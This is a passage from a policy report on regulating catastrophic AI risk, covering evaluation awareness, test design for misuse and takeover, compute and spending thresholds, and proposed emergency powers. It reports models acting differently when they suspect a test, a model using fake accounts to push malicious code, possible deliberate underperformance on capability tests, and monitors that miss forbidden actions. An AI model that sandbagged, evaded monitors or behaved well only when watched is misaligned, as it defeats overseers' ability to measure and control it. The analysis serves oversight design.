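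This weakens the excuse that a model behaved badly in a test because it knew nothing was at stake. A model that persuades itself on poor grounds that people aren't real could harm real people while believing it is in a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad behaviour in tests as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

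### Evaluation awareness

Good behaviour in a test is harder to interpret when the model suspects it is being tested. AISI found that, in 96 per cent of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. A model can suspect this and still behave as it otherwise would, so the figure doesn't show how misleading the tests were.

Anthropic has published a narrower measure, the share of transcripts in which awareness of a test appeared to shape something the model chose to do. It found these transcripts using tools that read the model's internal activity. Another LessWrong post, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), reports that the share was 43 per cent for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. The post criticises Anthropic for hardly estimating how much this awareness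 changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Testers could get some idea by running the same scenarios with and without the clues that reveal the test, though they can't be sure of having removed every clue.

The gap has already caused a disagreement between Anthropic and AISI. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in reruns of the July test, and the two differ over whether better training or awareness of the test explains it, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The test results fit both explanations. Better training would mean the newer models are safer, but if they behaved better because they recognized the test, they may be no safer than Mythos 5.

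Uplift trials are much less vulnerable to models that behave well only under observation, because they measure whether volunteers complete a task, and a model can't make someone succeed by behaving well for an examiner. Participants in the 2025 biology trial sent an average of 23 prompts a day, most of them presumably ordinary questions from confused beginners, so there was little to identify any one prompt as part of a test. A model could still make the uplift look too small by withholding help. But a model that refuses to help is useless to someone who wants to cause an epidemic, whereas people worried about takeover fear precisely the model that behaves well only when observed.

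### One model and two test plans

Suppose a company has begun using a finished model for internal research and must decide whether to release it. One group of testers checks whether people could misuse the model, and another checks whether the model could take over. All the figures in this example are invented.

The misuse testers recruit 700 beginners to attempt stand-in biology tasks. Half get the model with its filters off, and the rest use the internet. In the internet group 6 per cent finish the tasks, compared with 12 per cent in the model group, an uplift of six percentage points with a 95 per cent range from about two to ten. The testers then turn the filters back on, and experts spend 40 hours looking for a universal jailbreak without finding one.

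They conclude that the model would help a beginner but that the safeguards would usually prevent it. That supports releasing the model through the company's own servers, with the filters on and staff watching for suspicious accounts, but not publishing the weights, since the filters would then be easy to remove.

The takeover testers find that the model has a time horizon of 30 hours and most of the skills for copying itself. They put it in 1,000 simulated situations where it could switch off monitoring or take more access than it needs, and it never does. If something never happens in n independent trials, its true rate could still reasonably be as high as about 3/n, or 0.3 per cent here. But the model showed signs of suspecting a test in 900 of the situations. If the testers count only the other 100, the limit rises to 3 per cent, and the model may have suspected a test in some of those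 without showing it.

The testers also plant 100 forbidden actions in the company's records, and the monitor catches 80. If agents inside the company had 1,000 comparable opportunities a day, a 3 per cent rate would mean 30 forbidden actions a day, of which the monitor would miss six. The true number of forbidden actions could be zero, but the testers can't honestly promise the company that it is.

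| | Misuse plan | Takeover plan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main evidence | Uplift of six points, and no jailbreak in 40 hours | Escape skills, with no bad behaviour in 1,000 situations |
| Main doubt | Whether better attackers would get past the filters | Whether the model behaved well because it suspected a test |
| Public release | Yes, with safeguards, but keep the weights private | Yes as a chatbot, but not yet as an agent with wide access |
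| Use inside the company | Not covered | Cut its access to weights and monitoring systems, and have staff approve its changes |

The plans are largely similar for the public release. They differ most over the company's own use of the model, which began before either group had started work. The takeover testers would have wanted to see the model before it got access to the company's systems.

A regulator, or a company applying its own capability thresholds, still has to decide how much risk is acceptable. Test results can't settle that, and according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the Trends Report isn't intended to make policy recommendations. But a result can change one decision without changing the other. If an expert had broken the filters in ten minutes, the misuse testers would have asked for a delay, while the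 takeover testers' advice about internal use would have stayed the same. If the monitor had caught only 40 of the 100 planted actions, the takeover testers would have changed their advice and the misuse testers would not. A large jump in hacking skill would have worried both groups.

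## Which models are covered: compute, spending and capability thresholds

Recruiting 700 volunteers or building 1,000 simulated situations makes sense for only a handful of models. Hugging Face alone hosts more than two million, nearly all of them harmless, so a law on catastrophic risk needs an easy way to decide which models to examine closely. Most lawmakers have used training compute. Some have added the developer's revenue or spending, and a few have preferred to use the model's capabilities.

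### Counting operations

A developer can usually estimate training compute from two quantities that it chooses before training begins:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The parameters are the model's adjustable numbers, mostly its weights. Tokens are the small units in which a model reads its data, such as pieces of words. For each token, making a prediction takes roughly two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more per parameter. For models that use only a fraction of their parameters on each token, the formula counts only the active ones.

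An annex to the European Commission's (2025) guidelines on the AI Act explains how to estimate training compute. One example, reported in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, is a language model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens. The formula based on parameters and tokens gives 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, matching the Commission's figure. Another example starts from the hardware, as the formula in the background section did. A model trained for 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s used 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, which implies that the chips ran at about half their rated speed. An inspector who doubts a developer's token count can therefore check it against the chips the developer rented.

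The compute count also gives early warning. The hypothetical run of 100,000 chips in the background section would pass 10^25 FLOP after about three days and 10^26 after 29 days, leaving 71 days of training.

### The legal thresholds

| Text | Training compute | Other conditions | Main consequence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose model | More than 10^23 FLOP, as a guide | Can generate language, images or video, and do many kinds of task | Technical documentation and a copyright policy |
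| EU AI Act, systemic risk | More than 10^25 FLOP | Must be a general-purpose model | Evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports and security |
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023, revoked) | More than 10^26 FLOP, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | None for this interim test | Reports to the federal government |
| California SB 53, New York RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315 | More than 10^26 FLOP | Heavier duties for large developers, in California those with annual revenue above $500 million | Transparency and incident reports; safety frameworks from large developers |
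| FRONTIER Act, July text | More than 10^26 FLOP | Heavier duties at two levels of revenue and spending | Similar, plus licensed outside assessors for the largest developers |

The EU's lowest threshold, 10^23 FLOP, is meant to identify general-purpose models rather than dangerous ones. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says this amount is typical for a model with one billion parameters and a large dataset, but isn't an absolute rule.

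CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by a Washington research organisation, traces the American threshold of 10^26 to the 2023 order. It also uses estimates by the research group Epoch AI to count the models above each threshold in May 2026. Only Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5 exceeded 10^26. Around fifteen more models were between 10^25 and 10^26, so the lower threshold covered about six times as many models.

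The short list is a concern for anyone relying on compute thresholds, because it omits Mythos, the model that had alarmed the White House a month earlier, and every successor to GPT-4.5. Some of those models may have needed less compute. Others may be missing because their developers don't publish the figure and outsiders couldn't estimate it. The law can still bind these developers, since they know their own totals, but the public can't easily tell which models it covers.

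The EU treats its 10^25 compute threshold as a presumption. A developer may contest it, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), and the Commission can designate a general-purpose model that falls below it. Compute therefore serves as a first filter, and mistakes in either direction can be corrected. These exceptions make the rule less predictable, since a small developer can't be sure that the Commission won't designate its model. FRONTIER's July definition of a frontier model has no such exceptions.

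The 10^25 threshold dates from 2023 and is also becoming outdated. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, wrote in April that tens of models were likely to pass it within months. Experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission hadn't committed to one. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that in February the Commission made a review of the threshold one of its priorities for the year and gave lower priority to the criteria for systemic risk. Raising the threshold would reduce the workload of the AI Office's 36 evaluators, but it wouldn't help them decide which smaller models to designate.

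### A separate number for biology

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, set a lower compute threshold for biological models because of fears that they could contribute to a mass-casualty attack. Developers of models above the thresholds had to tell the government about their training runs, how they protected the weights and how the models did in safety tests. The threshold was 10^26 FLOP for most models and 10^23, a thousand times lower, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA or protein. Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

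The order didn't explain why it chose 10^23, but there is a good reason to set a lower threshold for DNA models than for general-purpose ones. A model that only has to learn the patterns in DNA can become expert with much less training than one that must also learn law, history and programming.

Evo 2 shows how far apart the two numbers are. The Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California, released it in 2025. It reads and writes DNA, and biologists use it to predict the effects of mutations and to design new sequences. The largest version has about 40 billion parameters and trained on 9.3 trillion tokens, each a single letter of DNA:

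6 × 40 billion × 9.3 trillion ≈ 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP

Evo 2's training compute is therefore about 22 times the biological threshold. It would have to be 4.5 times larger to reach the EU's threshold for systemic risk and 45 times larger to reach the American threshold of 10^26. The hypothetical cluster of 100,000 chips could have trained Evo 2 in less than 16 hours.

Even a much larger successor to Evo 2 might escape the current laws. FRONTIER's July text, published by the U.S. House of Representatives, applies only to foundation models, defined as "designed for generality of output" and adaptable to many tasks. The EU has a similar rule, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* says that a specialised model for weather forecasting or transcription falls outside it, however much compute it uses. Arc calls Evo 2 a foundation model for biology, and a lawyer might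 argue that predicting mutations and designing genomes are distinct tasks. But a model that produces only DNA sequences doesn't fit either definition well. The Commission's power to designate smaller models wouldn't help, because it covers only general-purpose ones.

Exceeding the 10^23 threshold doesn't make Evo 2 dangerous. Its developers left viruses that infect animals and plants out of the training data to make the model poor at designing them. A version trained on those viruses would use almost the same compute and might be much more dangerous. For biology models, a rule about training data might therefore work better than a rule about compute, or a regulator could use compute to find the models and then check their training data. A developer could also easily have avoided the order's 10^23 threshold by adding enough text that biological sequences no longer made up most of the data.

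A model like this would help a team of experts more than it would help the four amateurs in the epidemic scenario. The lower threshold is therefore at least as useful to people who worry about extinction from an engineered virus as to those who worry about a smaller epidemic, but it does nothing about an AI takeover.

When California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he warned that "smaller, specialized models" might prove as dangerous as the large ones it covered, or more so. A year later he signed SB 53, which keeps the training compute threshold of 10^26 operations. CSIS found that an earlier draft of SB 53 would have required the attorney general to report to the legislature if less well-resourced developers came to pose a substantial catastrophic risk, but the legislature dropped that clause.

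### What a compute count misses

The compute needed to reach a given level of skill keeps falling. DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025 that rivalled OpenAI's best reasoning model at the time, was built on a model with 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens. The formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for that base model, a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of the American one. If the compute needed for a given skill halved every year, an illustrative rate, a skill that needed 10^26 FLOP in 2026 would need only 1.25 × 10^25 in 2029.

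FRONTIER's July text tells a new under secretary of commerce to set the threshold so that it includes the models that present catastrophic risk and excludes the rest, taking account of advances in efficiency. But it allows the official only to raise the threshold. If a cheap model became dangerous, the criteria would call for a lower threshold, which the official would have no power to set. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary from the Canary Institute, asks the sponsors to let officials lower the threshold instead of raising it. Letting them do both would be better still, because otherwise models could stay covered long after people knew they were harmless.

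The total also leaves out the compute used to run the model. Running a model takes about two operations per active parameter for each token it writes. If a model with 100 billion active parameters writes a million tokens of reasoning about one problem, it uses about 2 × 10^17 FLOP, 500 million times less than the American threshold. A user could have the model write a thousand times more reasoning, and perhaps get a far better plan for an attack, without affecting whether the law covers the model. Counting this compute would not solve the problem, because the total would mostly measure how popular a model was, and a developer couldn't know it in advance.

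Distillation, the training of a small model on a stronger one's outputs, is another way to avoid a compute threshold. The EU counts the original model's compute as well. FRONTIER adds the compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to that of the original training run, but only when a developer changes an existing model. A distilled model is usually a new one, so the stronger model's compute probably doesn't count. An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act did cover distilled models that cost at least $5 million. The legislature removed the clause, and CSIS thinks it had a good reason, because developers might find other ways to make small models powerful that the clause would not cover. The EU's rule also has a practical weakness, because a company that has copied a rival's model without permission is unlikely to tell the regulator which one.

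The EU treats a company that modifies someone else's model as a new provider only if the change is significant. As a guide, that means using more than a third of the model's original training compute, according to Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. If the company can't find out the original figure for a model with systemic risk, it can use a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, as the threshold. Stripping the safeguards from a published model takes a tiny fraction of that, so the test would miss the modification a terrorist is most likely to want, although it makes sense for deciding who should write the technical documentation.

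A compute threshold can let officials learn that a powerful model exists before its release, but that helps only if some duty begins before release too. Under FRONTIER's July text, a company becomes a frontier developer once it has started training a model above the threshold. But its transparency report is due only when it deploys the model, meaning when it makes the model available to outsiders. That would have been too late for the incidents of summer 2026.

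### Revenue and spending

Compute identifies models, while revenue and spending identify developers that can afford to comply. An annual audit costs little to a company that spends billions on training but might ruin a start-up. Lawmakers have tried several versions:

- SB 1047 would have covered models above 10^26 FLOP only if the training compute cost at least $100 million. It also had a lower cost test for fine-tuned models.
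- A Michigan bill, not yet law, would cover a developer that had spent more than $5 million in compute on one model and more than $100 million on all its models in the previous year.
- California's current law puts the heavier duties on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The other state laws follow it closely.

The Michigan figures seem to be a response to R1, which reportedly cost only $6 million to train. The cost of a final training run can be misleading because it leaves out the experiments the developer ran to work out how to do it, so adding up a year's spending is a sensible correction.

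Revenue is also a poor guide because a company can raise billions from investors and train a frontier model without selling anything. The Future of Privacy Forum pointed out that the federal discussion draft of June 2026 applied even its basic duties only to developers with revenue above $50 million, whereas the states used revenue only to identify large developers. The Canary Institute's commentary named Safe Superintelligence, which had a valuation of $32 billion and almost nothing on its website, as the company that might benefit from the federal threshold.

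The July bill removed the revenue condition from the basic duties and added spending to the heavier ones. All the amounts cover the preceding three years:

| Tier | Revenue | AI development spending | Added duties |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Transparency reports and incident reports |
| Large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Published safety framework, annual audit, registration, reports on catastrophic risk from internal use |
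| Very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a licensed outside organisation |

Companies in each tier must also meet the duties of the tiers below it, according to the summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The Canary Institute estimated that about five companies would be in the top tier, and it considered the problem of rich companies with no revenue to be solved.

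The bill's two higher tiers require both revenue and spending, so a company that spent $10 billion and earned nothing would stay in the lowest tier. If it never released a model, it would not have to publish a transparency report. It also wouldn't have to publish a safety framework or report on the risks of its internal use. It would still have to report critical safety incidents, but it would be responsible for detecting them itself, with no audit required.

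This gap matters much more for takeover than for misuse, because the takeover scenario starts much like this, with a company keeping its best model in-house and using it to improve the next one. Applying the higher tiers to any company that meets either the revenue or the spending threshold, instead of requiring both, would close it. The drafters may have wanted to protect research start-ups, but a start-up that has spent $1 billion can presumably afford an auditor.

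Spending is an even weaker indicator of capability for specialised biology models. A non-profit institute that trained a successor to Evo 2 would be unlikely to reach FRONTIER's large tier, whatever the model could do.

### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold avoids these problems by measuring skill directly. The June 2026 order does this for hacking, using the NSA's classified benchmark. Mark Warner's Secure AI Act, a Senate bill, would make government access to frontier models mandatory. It defines a frontier model by what it can do and has no fixed compute threshold, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*. Coverage would depend on how well a model hacked, regardless of its cost.

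AI companies have used capability thresholds for longer, in the safety frameworks that they write for themselves. These set levels of skill and specify the safeguards that a model needs when it reaches each one. The companies revise them often, so the table gives the version:

| Company and version | Biological and chemical weapons | AI research | Escaping human control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
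| OpenAI, April 2025 | "High": helps a person with basic training make a known threat. "Critical": helps an expert create a highly dangerous new one, or does the whole job without people | "High": like giving each researcher a capable engineer as an assistant. "Critical": fully automated research | Under study, with no threshold |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Lower: helps people with a basic technical background. Higher: greatly helps a state programme with expert staff | Lower: does the work of an entry-level researcher. Higher: dramatically speeds up progress | No separate threshold, but the lower research level requires an account of the risk from misaligned goals |
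| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | One level: helps groups with low or medium resources enough to cause severe harm | One level for faster progress, another for automating a whole research team | Exploratory levels for reasoning good enough to undermine human control |

OpenAI's levels reflect the scale of possible harm as well as a model's capabilities. Its framework aims to prevent "severe harm", which means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That is far above California's minimum, so a developer that relied on OpenAI's definition alone would miss some of the risks that the state wants assessed. The framework requires safeguards before release for a "High" model and during development for a "Critical" one.

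None of the frameworks has a level for extinction, but their higher weapons levels concern new threats and expert teams, the cases that matter most for extinction. Their research levels concern the speed of AI progress, which is mostly a worry about takeover. The companies therefore give some weight to both the mass-casualty and extinction framings, but they don't measure either by the number of deaths.

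These thresholds have weaknesses. Words such as "greatly" and "dramatically" are open to interpretation, and the company that wants to release a model usually decides whether the model has reached a threshold. Companies can also loosen their own rules. OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and loosened an earlier commitment to hold back unilaterally if its safeguards weren't ready.

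Laws with compute thresholds depend on these frameworks more than their wording suggests. FRONTIER's July text would require large developers to identify the thresholds they use to judge whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and to use the results when deciding whether to release the model or use it internally. Compute and money would determine which developers must set capability thresholds, but the developers would choose those thresholds themselves, subject to minimum requirements that officials would write later.

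Companies also need a simple way to decide which models to test fully, because they can't run every test on every version. Anthropic's May 2025 policy called for a full assessment when a model had four times the "effective compute" (compute adjusted for better training methods) of the last one assessed, or after six months of accumulated improvements. Counting improvements as well as operations addresses some weaknesses of a fixed FLOP threshold, but outsiders would find the adjusted figure much harder to check.

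### Does the framing determine the threshold?

People who fear an existential catastrophe would presumably prefer compute thresholds, because they can apply before training ends. People who fear mass-casualty scenarios could instead wait for a finished model and test it in a specific field such as biology.

Some American texts fit this pattern. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, covers loss of control and "scheming behavior". It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and Congress would have to approve any change to that definition, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The June 2026 order, which is about hacking, uses a capability test instead.

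But this pattern has too many exceptions to be a rule. The 2023 order used a compute threshold for biology, the standard example of a mass-casualty danger. Companies use capability thresholds for automated AI research, one of the main worries about takeover. SB 53 uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations for terrorism and for models that evade control, and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill also covers misuse by foreign adversaries. The SAFE AI Act draft, which Hashim and colleagues consider the first bill to address self-improving AI, would let officials set limits on either capability growth or development inputs.

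Developers save copies of a model throughout training and can test them, so a capability threshold can also apply before training ends. This weakens the argument for compute thresholds based on timing, although a compute threshold still gives notice before the run starts.

A better reason for someone worried about takeover to want a compute threshold is that a model can deliberately underperform on a capability test but can't change how many operations went into its training. Its developer can still lie about the number. Uplift trials are harder to game, so people worried about misuse have less need of a measure that the model can't manipulate. But compute is a seriously incomplete measure of takeover risk, since it doesn't capture a model's propensities or the access it has been given.

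The two framings may differ more on which way a threshold should move over time. A model that can guide a beginner through making a virus becomes more dangerous with age, even as better models appear, because it gets cheaper and more people have a copy. Anyone worried about that would want the compute threshold to fall as training becomes more efficient. To take over, a system would probably have to outwit defenders who have the best AI of the time, so an old model poses less takeover risk each year and the threshold could rise with the frontier. Cyberattacks are somewhere in between, since defenders can use newer models to repair the flaws that older ones find. FRONTIER allows the threshold to be raised but never lowered, which would be easier to defend if takeover were the only danger. But the bill also covers biological weapons, and for those it could leave out the cheap models that a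 small group would be most likely to use.

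## Which powers and defences each kind of scenario calls for

A law that covers a model achieves little unless officials can act on it. They can act before a developer starts training, while it uses the model internally, when it releases the model, or once harm has begun. The risk of an AI takeover mostly supports early measures, because later ones depend on people still being in charge. Policies against misuse can rely more on later measures, since an epidemic or a blackout leaves a working government to respond.

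### Before training: bans and an international halt

Misuse gives a government little reason to stop a training run, since officials can usually wait to see what the finished model can do. Training data is the main exception, because harmful material has to be removed before training starts. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text about biological threats, and the resulting models still lacked that knowledge after far more hostile retraining than ordinary safeguards can withstand. Such filtering may be the best safeguard available for a model whose weights the developer plans to publish.

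Someone who expects a takeover may see finishing the model as the dangerous step, because the company will start using it at once and tests may not reveal its goals. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published a 30-word statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". Hinton, Bengio, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and former Trump adviser Steve Bannon signed it. The statement doesn't specify who would enforce the ban or how anyone would recognise superintelligence before building it. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) describes a US bill that would make the ban permanent and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence.

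The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit whose leaders expect superintelligence to kill everyone, has published a much more detailed proposal. Its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), describes a coalition led by the United States and China. The main rules are:

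- Nobody may train a model with more than 10^24 FLOP.
- Inspectors monitor training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP.
- Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips must keep it in a declared facility.
- Members restrict research that would make training much more efficient.

The limit on chips helps enforce the limit on training. If each chip can perform 10^15 operations per second and runs at 40 per cent of full speed, 16 chips would take about 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and five years to reach 10^24. The hypothetical cluster of 100,000 chips would reach 10^24 in seven hours. Inspectors could therefore concentrate on large sites, which use a lot of electricity and are hard to hide. Few companies make advanced chips, so a coalition could also track new chips from the factory.

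The limit would stop much more than superintelligence. Both Evo 2 and the base model for DeepSeek's R1 used more than 10^24 FLOP, so nobody could train a successor on the same scale. The limit would also become less effective as training became more efficient, which is why the draft restricts research as well as chips. But inspectors would find it harder to learn what a few mathematicians are working on than to count chips.

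Dealing with a country that refuses to stop is harder. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI accept that governments would have to be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by force. If the data centre belonged to a nuclear power, the attack could start a war that killed hundreds of millions of people. Those governments would be risking a mass-casualty disaster to prevent an existential catastrophe. Someone who thinks superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone might accept that risk, but someone who puts the chance of extinction at 0.38 per cent probably wouldn't.

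Another objection is that the coalition would control the world's most important computing hardware, with inspectors and intelligence agencies to protect its monopoly. The draft forbids even the leading members to build superintelligence, but they would have the best opportunity to cheat, and a government that cheated successfully could establish the unshakeable dictatorship that Greaves describes. An agreement that let rival powers inspect each other would reduce this danger but expose commercial and military secrets.

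Many people inside the industry want something milder. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. A government could build these tools for slowing development before deciding whether to use them.

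### During internal use: access, shutdown and limits on growth

The incidents of summer 2026 happened during internal use, so people worried about takeover want rules on what a company may let its own models do. A rule might deny a model access to its own weights or require staff to approve the model's changes to important software.

Fear of misuse supports only some of these measures. Both framings justify strong security around the weights, because a hostile state could steal an unreleased model. But if the only worry is an outsider with bad intentions, staff don't need to check the model's own work.

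Congress has at least two narrow bills on the subject:

- Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) describes the AI Kill Switch Act. Developers of the most powerful systems would have to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down.
- The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would have CAISI (now CAISSI) track how well AI systems can develop their successors without people.

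A kill switch would help in both kinds of scenario. A company could use it to cut off a gang planning an attack with a hosted model, or to stop an agent that had begun to misbehave. It wouldn't work on weights that had left the company's computers. It would also fail if, as in the takeover scenario, too many people depended on the model. The monitoring bill would give officials earlier notice but wouldn't by itself let them act.

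The draft SAFE AI Act goes much further. Hashim and colleagues quote a provision that would let the testing body make companies "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development. The body could also require "meaningful human oversight", and so could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

Suppose officials allowed the time horizon of a company's best model to double at most once a year. A horizon of 27 hours could then grow to 54 hours in 12 months. If horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would reach about 270 hours in the same period. The slower pace would give testers more time to study each model before the next one arrived, which matters most to people who fear that nobody will spot a hidden goal in time.

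Officials may be able to measure growth in time horizons even if the estimates of how long tasks take people are badly wrong, because an error that affects every model equally mostly cancels out when they compare one year with the next. The bigger problem is that a company, which today wants its models to score well, would want its best model to score just below the ceiling under a growth limit. It could achieve this by giving the model poor tools or too little time. A model might also underperform deliberately. A limit on computing power or on the number of AI agents doing research would be harder to cheat, but better methods could make it obsolete.

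A limit in one country would also leave foreign developers free to catch up. For someone worried about takeover, that could defeat the purpose, since the dangerous model might then come from a less careful company abroad. The growth limit would need either an international agreement or a lead large enough for the country's developers to slow down and still stay ahead.

### At release: staged access and the export-control case

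Release is the natural point for a government to intervene against misuse, because outsiders are about to get access to the model. Developers can release it in stages, perhaps starting with companies that defend important software, then customers whose identity they have checked, then everyone. They would publish the weights last, if at all.

Staged access works better against cyberattacks than against epidemics. A software company that gets the model first can find and fix flaws in its products, but its customers are protected only once they install the fixes. If the head start lasts 30 days and a hospital takes 60 days to install them, the hospital is exposed for a month after the model's wider release. Vaccine developers can also use early access, but they can't develop a vaccine and immunise a population in 30 days.

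In a takeover scenario, a slow release helps mainly because fewer systems depend on the model if something goes wrong. It does not restrict the developer's own use of the model.

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models over fears of misuse. Ten days earlier, Trump had signed an order that ruled out mandatory licences for new models. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that Commerce acted after researchers found ways around the models' safeguards. The department sent an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence to export a particular product, so officials do not have to write a general rule. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July. The administration also asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 for a time.

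Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a de facto licensing system. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by ARI, an advocacy group that wants stricter AI rules, uses almost the same words. The government had shown that it could stop a commercial release within days, using a law that Congress wrote for other purposes, but it hadn't told developers how good their safeguards had to be. The next company would have to guess.

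Export controls also apply only when something goes to a foreign country or a foreign person. A company with users and staff from all over the world can hardly avoid that, which probably explains why a licence requirement led to a general withdrawal. But the controls would do much less to restrict a model that American staff used inside an American company, so they are a poor tool against the early stages of a takeover.

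### What the three bills would let officials do

The bills before Congress would replace this improvisation with explicit powers. Hashim and colleagues compare the revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act draft, all of which would let the government block dangerous models. The table takes the details of FRONTIER's emergency orders from the bill's July text.

| Bill | Main power | Earliest point at which it applies | Who does the testing |
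| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FRONTIER | Temporary emergency orders | During development, if the risk is imminent | Licensed private assessors |
| MONITOR | Approval before release | At release | Independent organisations |
| SAFE AI draft | Binding safety standards, blocking orders and possible limits on growth | Before internal use, or during development for growth limits | Government evaluators inside the companies |

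Under FRONTIER's July text, the secretary of commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". According to the summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, a provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and any renewal would require a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Violating an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day.

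An order could cover internal use, so it could reach a model before any customer had seen it. But the word "imminent" suits an attack much better than a slow takeover. Intelligence that a terrorist group was using a model to make a toxin would clearly qualify. If ministries were gradually coming to depend on a model, the threat might not look imminent until it was too late to remove the model. Each order would also apply to only one developer. If horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, competitors' horizons would more than double during the 135 days of the first two orders.

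The July text would also have made these orders the only way any federal official could restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. That would have ruled out another export-control letter on those grounds, though officials could still have sent one if they gave a different reason.

Anthropic has proposed a similar limit. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes a draft under which the government could block a model only for a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm above California's minimum. That minimum is low, but officials would have to be fairly sure the harm was close. A 1 per cent chance of an existential catastrophe over ten years would probably not meet this test, although the expected death toll is enormous.

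MONITOR's approval requirement keeps a model off the market until someone is satisfied with it, whereas an emergency order leaves the model available until officials find a reason to act. Whether requiring approval is sensible depends partly on the size of the feared disaster. Suppose holding back a model for a year would cost $10 billion in lost benefits and remove the danger completely. At $7 million per life, Shulman and Thornley's lowest figure, the delay is worth it if the model has more than about a 1.4 per cent chance of causing an epidemic that kills 100,000 people. For extinction, the break-even chance is about 1 in 5.7 million, counting only people alive today. Nobody can measure a probability that small, so an official who took the extinction calculation literally might never approve a model.

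In September, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Senator Schiff wrote of having heard about "the existential threat to humankind" for years, and of developers losing control of AI agents. But approval before release comes after the stage that most worries people who fear a takeover. Schiff also praised the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies, who could notice problems earlier, but their warnings help only if someone can act on them before release.

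The SAFE AI draft is best suited to takeover scenarios. Government evaluators would test models before companies used them internally, and growth limits could apply to the whole process of building successor models. The draft would also help against misuse, because models would have to meet government safety standards before release. According to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the draft would reserve emergency powers for "serious and immediate danger".

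Most of the draft's measures would not start until 18 months after it became law, although the emergency powers would take effect almost immediately. At a doubling every 3.6 months, a 27-hour horizon would double five times in those 18 months, reaching about 860 hours, or five months of full-time work. The trend may not last that long, but if it does, the growth limits could take effect after much of the growth they were meant to control.

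### Outside defences: screening DNA, finding outbreaks and patching software

Governments can also make the rest of society harder to harm. To make an engineered virus, the four people in the epidemic scenario would probably have to buy synthetic DNA, which specialist companies build to order. A company that screens its orders follows roughly these steps:

1. Staff check who the customer is and whether the purchase makes sense.
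2. Software divides the ordered sequence into short, overlapping stretches and compares them with the genes of dangerous viruses, bacteria and toxins.
3. If a stretch matches a dangerous organism better than any harmless one, a biologist reviews the order.
4. The company fills the order, asks for more information, or refuses and alerts the authorities.

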